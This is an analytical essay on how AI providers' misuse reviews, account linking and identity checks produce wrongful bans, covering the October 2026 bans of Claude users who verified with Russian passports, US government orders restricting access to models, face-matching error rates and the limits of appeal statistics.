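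The third reviewer probably wouldn't do equally well, because reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If two reviewers mistake a crime novelist's questions about poison for misuse, the next one probably will too, unless that reviewer knows something the others didn't.

More review also means more reading of private chats. The second reviewer has to open all 14,700 conversations to clear them, and may need the rest of a person's history to understand one odd request. At five minutes each, that takes 1,225 hours. A provider would presumably give most of this work to a model. But on a service with 100 million conversations a day, staff who read only those left flagged by the second review would still open about 15,000 a day, nearly all from people who had done nothing wrong.

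### Blamed for somebody else's account

Linking accounts adds a different kind of error, because a wrong link counts one person's suspicion scores against another. Suppose two flatmates share a laptop and the provider treats their accounts as one. One studies computer security and has two sessions with a suspicion score of 0.45. The other is writing a thriller and has one session with the same score. If the provider reviews any account whose three highest scores add up to at least 1.2, neither flatmate would trigger a review alone, but their combined total of 1.35 would.

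A reviewer might notice that sessions attributed to one user come from two people. A ban that spreads through a wrong link is harder to correct. If a provider rightly bans 10,000 accounts, and one in twenty is wrongly linked to another person's account, it also bans 500 innocent people. Reading their chats doesn't necessarily reveal the mistake. A provider bars a returning offender because of who he is, since his new account usually hasn't done anything yet. The account of an innocent flatmate wrongly linked to him hasn't done anything either, so her clean record doesn't distinguish her from him.

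### Suspensions after a Russian passport

In October 2026, Claude users complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had closed their accounts as soon as they verified their identity with Russian documents. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) describes a Russian citizen who lives in New Zealand on a four-year visa. He used Claude for work, and Anthropic took a subscription payment two days before it blocked him. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences. Another user could still export his chats but couldn't send new requests, and his appeal failed.

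Anthropic hasn't commented on the complaints. A user in Georgia published what he said was the company's letter, which mentioned "a large number of signals" that broke its usage policy and said staff had confirmed the finding, but didn't say what he had done. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that nobody has independently established that the letter is authentic, or that nationality alone caused the bans.

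Anthropic publishes a list of the countries where it offers Claude, which includes New Zealand but not Russia. According to Meduza, the policy contains nothing about citizenship. Some people with Chinese passports have passed the check although China isn't on the list, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't simply bar citizens of unsupported countries.

The passport may have been only one of several signals. One version of Anthropic's help page lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a possible reason for a ban after verification. Someone who signed up in Moscow and later emigrated could have broken that rule years before showing a passport. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reports that an earlier wave of bans began on 1 October. The head of e-commerce at the Russian internet company Yandex was among those banned.

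It is unclear how many people these bans have affected. People who pass a check rarely post about it, so the complaints can't show what share of Russians failed. Life.ru's *Claude закрывает двери* (2026) quotes an engineer at MWS AI, a Russian company, who estimated that up to 90% of active Claude accounts in Russia may have met restrictions, from identity checks to complete blocks. This rough estimate covers only people inside Russia, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats Russians in New Zealand.

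Whether these bans were mistakes depends on the purpose of the check. A programmer in Moscow who reaches Claude through a VPN is breaking Anthropic's terms, so banning him correctly enforces its rules on supported countries. If the check is meant to catch misuse and he only writes software, the ban is a false positive.

### Four reasons to ask for a passport

Anthropic says on its help page that it verifies people to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. These aims require different facts about a person, and a passport supplies most of them.

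| Purpose | What the provider needs to know | Whom the rule is meant to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Whether this person already has an account or has lost one | People it has banned |
| Sanctions | Whether the name is on a government list | People on the list |
| Export rules | Nationality, location or both | Everybody in the restricted group |
| Age | Whether the person is over 18 | Children |

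Only the first purpose has much to do with split tasks, and it doesn't require nationality. Anthropic also accepts driving licences, which usually don't show nationality, so its check can't reliably sort users by citizenship unless they choose a passport.

A provider can collect documents for one purpose and later use them for another, or a government can make it do so. Banks may soon face something similar. The US Treasury's FinCEN has proposed changing what they must collect about the owners of business accounts, and one of the changes concerns immigration status, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

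### Washington's say over who gets access

The US government is increasingly involved in deciding who may use the strongest models. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing these models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other partners received it, and would work with officials to choose those "trusted partners". The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

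Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners in the US and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The government was apparently worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular AI model, and advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on their users' nationality.

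On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a few partners at the government's request. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the administration had to approve each customer. In its announcement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. It added that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. By 8 July the administration had agreed to a broad release.

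Reports that the government has a permanent power to choose AI companies' customers are less certain. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the government was now deciding which companies could use the newest models. One source said that Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse set up to find and fix software flaws, would put the White House in charge of approvals. A White House official denied this and told CNBC that the companies decide when and to whom they release their models. The text of the executive order supports the official's account, but the June directive showed that the government can remove a model regardless of the framework.

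Outsiders can't check how the White House's framework for testing AI models works. The White House finalised it in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it had not been published by 10 September, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found it still unpublished in mid-October. Critics on the left and right say the arrangement is effectively licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made that argument in June, and the Center for American Progress later warned that a president could use secret approvals to favour his own party or punish a company he disliked.

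Nearly all of this concerns companies that want a new model early. The June directive is the exception, since it covered anybody who used Fable 5. Network addresses would have helped Anthropic find users abroad, but not foreigners living in the United States. If the company had held every user's passport, it could have cut off foreigners and left Americans connected.

Supporters of verification can reasonably call that an improvement, since far fewer people would have lost access. But the shutdown of both models also hurt American businesses, giving them a reason to want the order lifted, and the government lifted it by the end of June. An order that affected only foreigners would probably have met less resistance and could have lasted longer. The same records would let a government exclude one nationality at a time.

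An anonymous credential that proves only uniqueness would not give the provider this option, but a government could require issuers to add nationality to the credential.

### People who can't pass

An identity check would unintentionally exclude some honest people. The World Bank estimates that roughly 850 million people lack official documents. Many of them don't use AI services today, so a check would turn away far fewer people than that, but it would also keep the current non-users from starting.

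Having a document isn't always enough to pass an identity check. Anthropic accepts originals from "most countries" and refuses expired documents, scans, temporary paper IDs and digital IDs. This excludes people who have only a temporary paper licence while they wait for the card, and refugees may have only temporary papers. The current rule would also exclude the European Union's digital identity wallet.

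Face-matching software, which compares a selfie with a passport photo, can also wrongly reject the document's real owner or accept an impostor. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that the rate of wrong acceptances often differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten to a hundred, while the rate of wrong rejections usually differed by a factor of less than three. Software has improved since then, but a provider should still measure both errors for its own users.

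Wrong matches become a bigger problem if a provider uses faces to stop one person from opening two accounts, because it has to compare each new user's face with every existing user's. With 100 million users and a false match rate of one in a million, the average new user would match about 100 strangers. To keep wrongful rejections near 1%, the false match rate would have to be about one in ten billion. Comparing document numbers avoids this problem, though someone with two passports could open two accounts.

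If a check required of every user turned away 2% of honest people, a service with 100 million users would shut out two million. They would lose access before asking anything, whereas a monitor's mistakes at least depend on what someone asked. Most would also fail the check again the next year.

### Appeals

Anthropic gives people several attempts at the check and a contact form if they still fail. Anyone it has banned can fill in an appeal form, and its Safeguards team investigates the appeal. Under an earlier version of the page, people had to log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form. The company doesn't say on the page how long appeals take or how many succeed.

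Users can't easily appeal an accusation that the provider won't describe. The subscriber in New Zealand could prove where he lives, but someone accused only of sending "signals" doesn't know what to disprove. Providers could still name the general type of problem, such as location, a link to a banned account, or the content of a chat, without giving offenders useful details.

Even accurate statistics on appeals would not show how many bans were mistaken. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake. If 50 of those 100 appeal, and so do 200 of the guilty because they have nothing to lose, a perfect reviewer would overturn 20% of the appeals, although only 10% of the bans were wrong. A reviewer who trusts the original signals would overturn none. To learn its real error rate, a provider would have to re-examine a random sample of all its bans, including those that nobody appealed.

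### Can a check clear innocent people?

Supporters of identity checks argue that the checks can reduce wrongful bans because suspected users can prove who they are. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic has defended the company's checks this way. TechCrunch (2026) reports that he described the June change to Anthropic's identity policy as an update to the appeals process for users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned.

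The argument is strongest when a document can show whether the accusation is true. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the company disables accounts that seem to belong to children and reinstates anyone who proves to the verification company Yoti that they are an adult. A passport could also help the innocent flatmate by showing that she isn't the person the provider banned.

A passport is much less useful to a user who was flagged for what they wrote. It can confirm a crime novelist's identity, but not why she asked about poison. Knowing her profession might help, but a reviewer could learn that from her explanation or her publisher's website.

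Base rates are a problem here too. Suppose each of the 14,700 wrongly flagged conversations and the six or seven real campaigns belongs to a different person, and the provider asks all of these people for documents. If 95% of the honest people pass, 735 fail because they lack a document, refuse to send one or run into a technical fault. If half the attackers pass with bought or borrowed documents, about three fail. A provider that banned everyone who failed would therefore ban 735 honest people and about three attackers, so more than 99% of those banned would be innocent.

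Whether that is better than having no check depends on what the provider would have done otherwise. If it would have banned all 14,700, the check spares nearly 14,000 of them a ban. If it would only have refused each of them one answer, the check gets 735 people banned who would otherwise have had a small inconvenience. The check can help innocent people when the provider uses it to lift a suspension, as with age, and accepts other evidence from those who have no document. By contrast, the Russians who complained in October said they could still use their accounts until they took the check.
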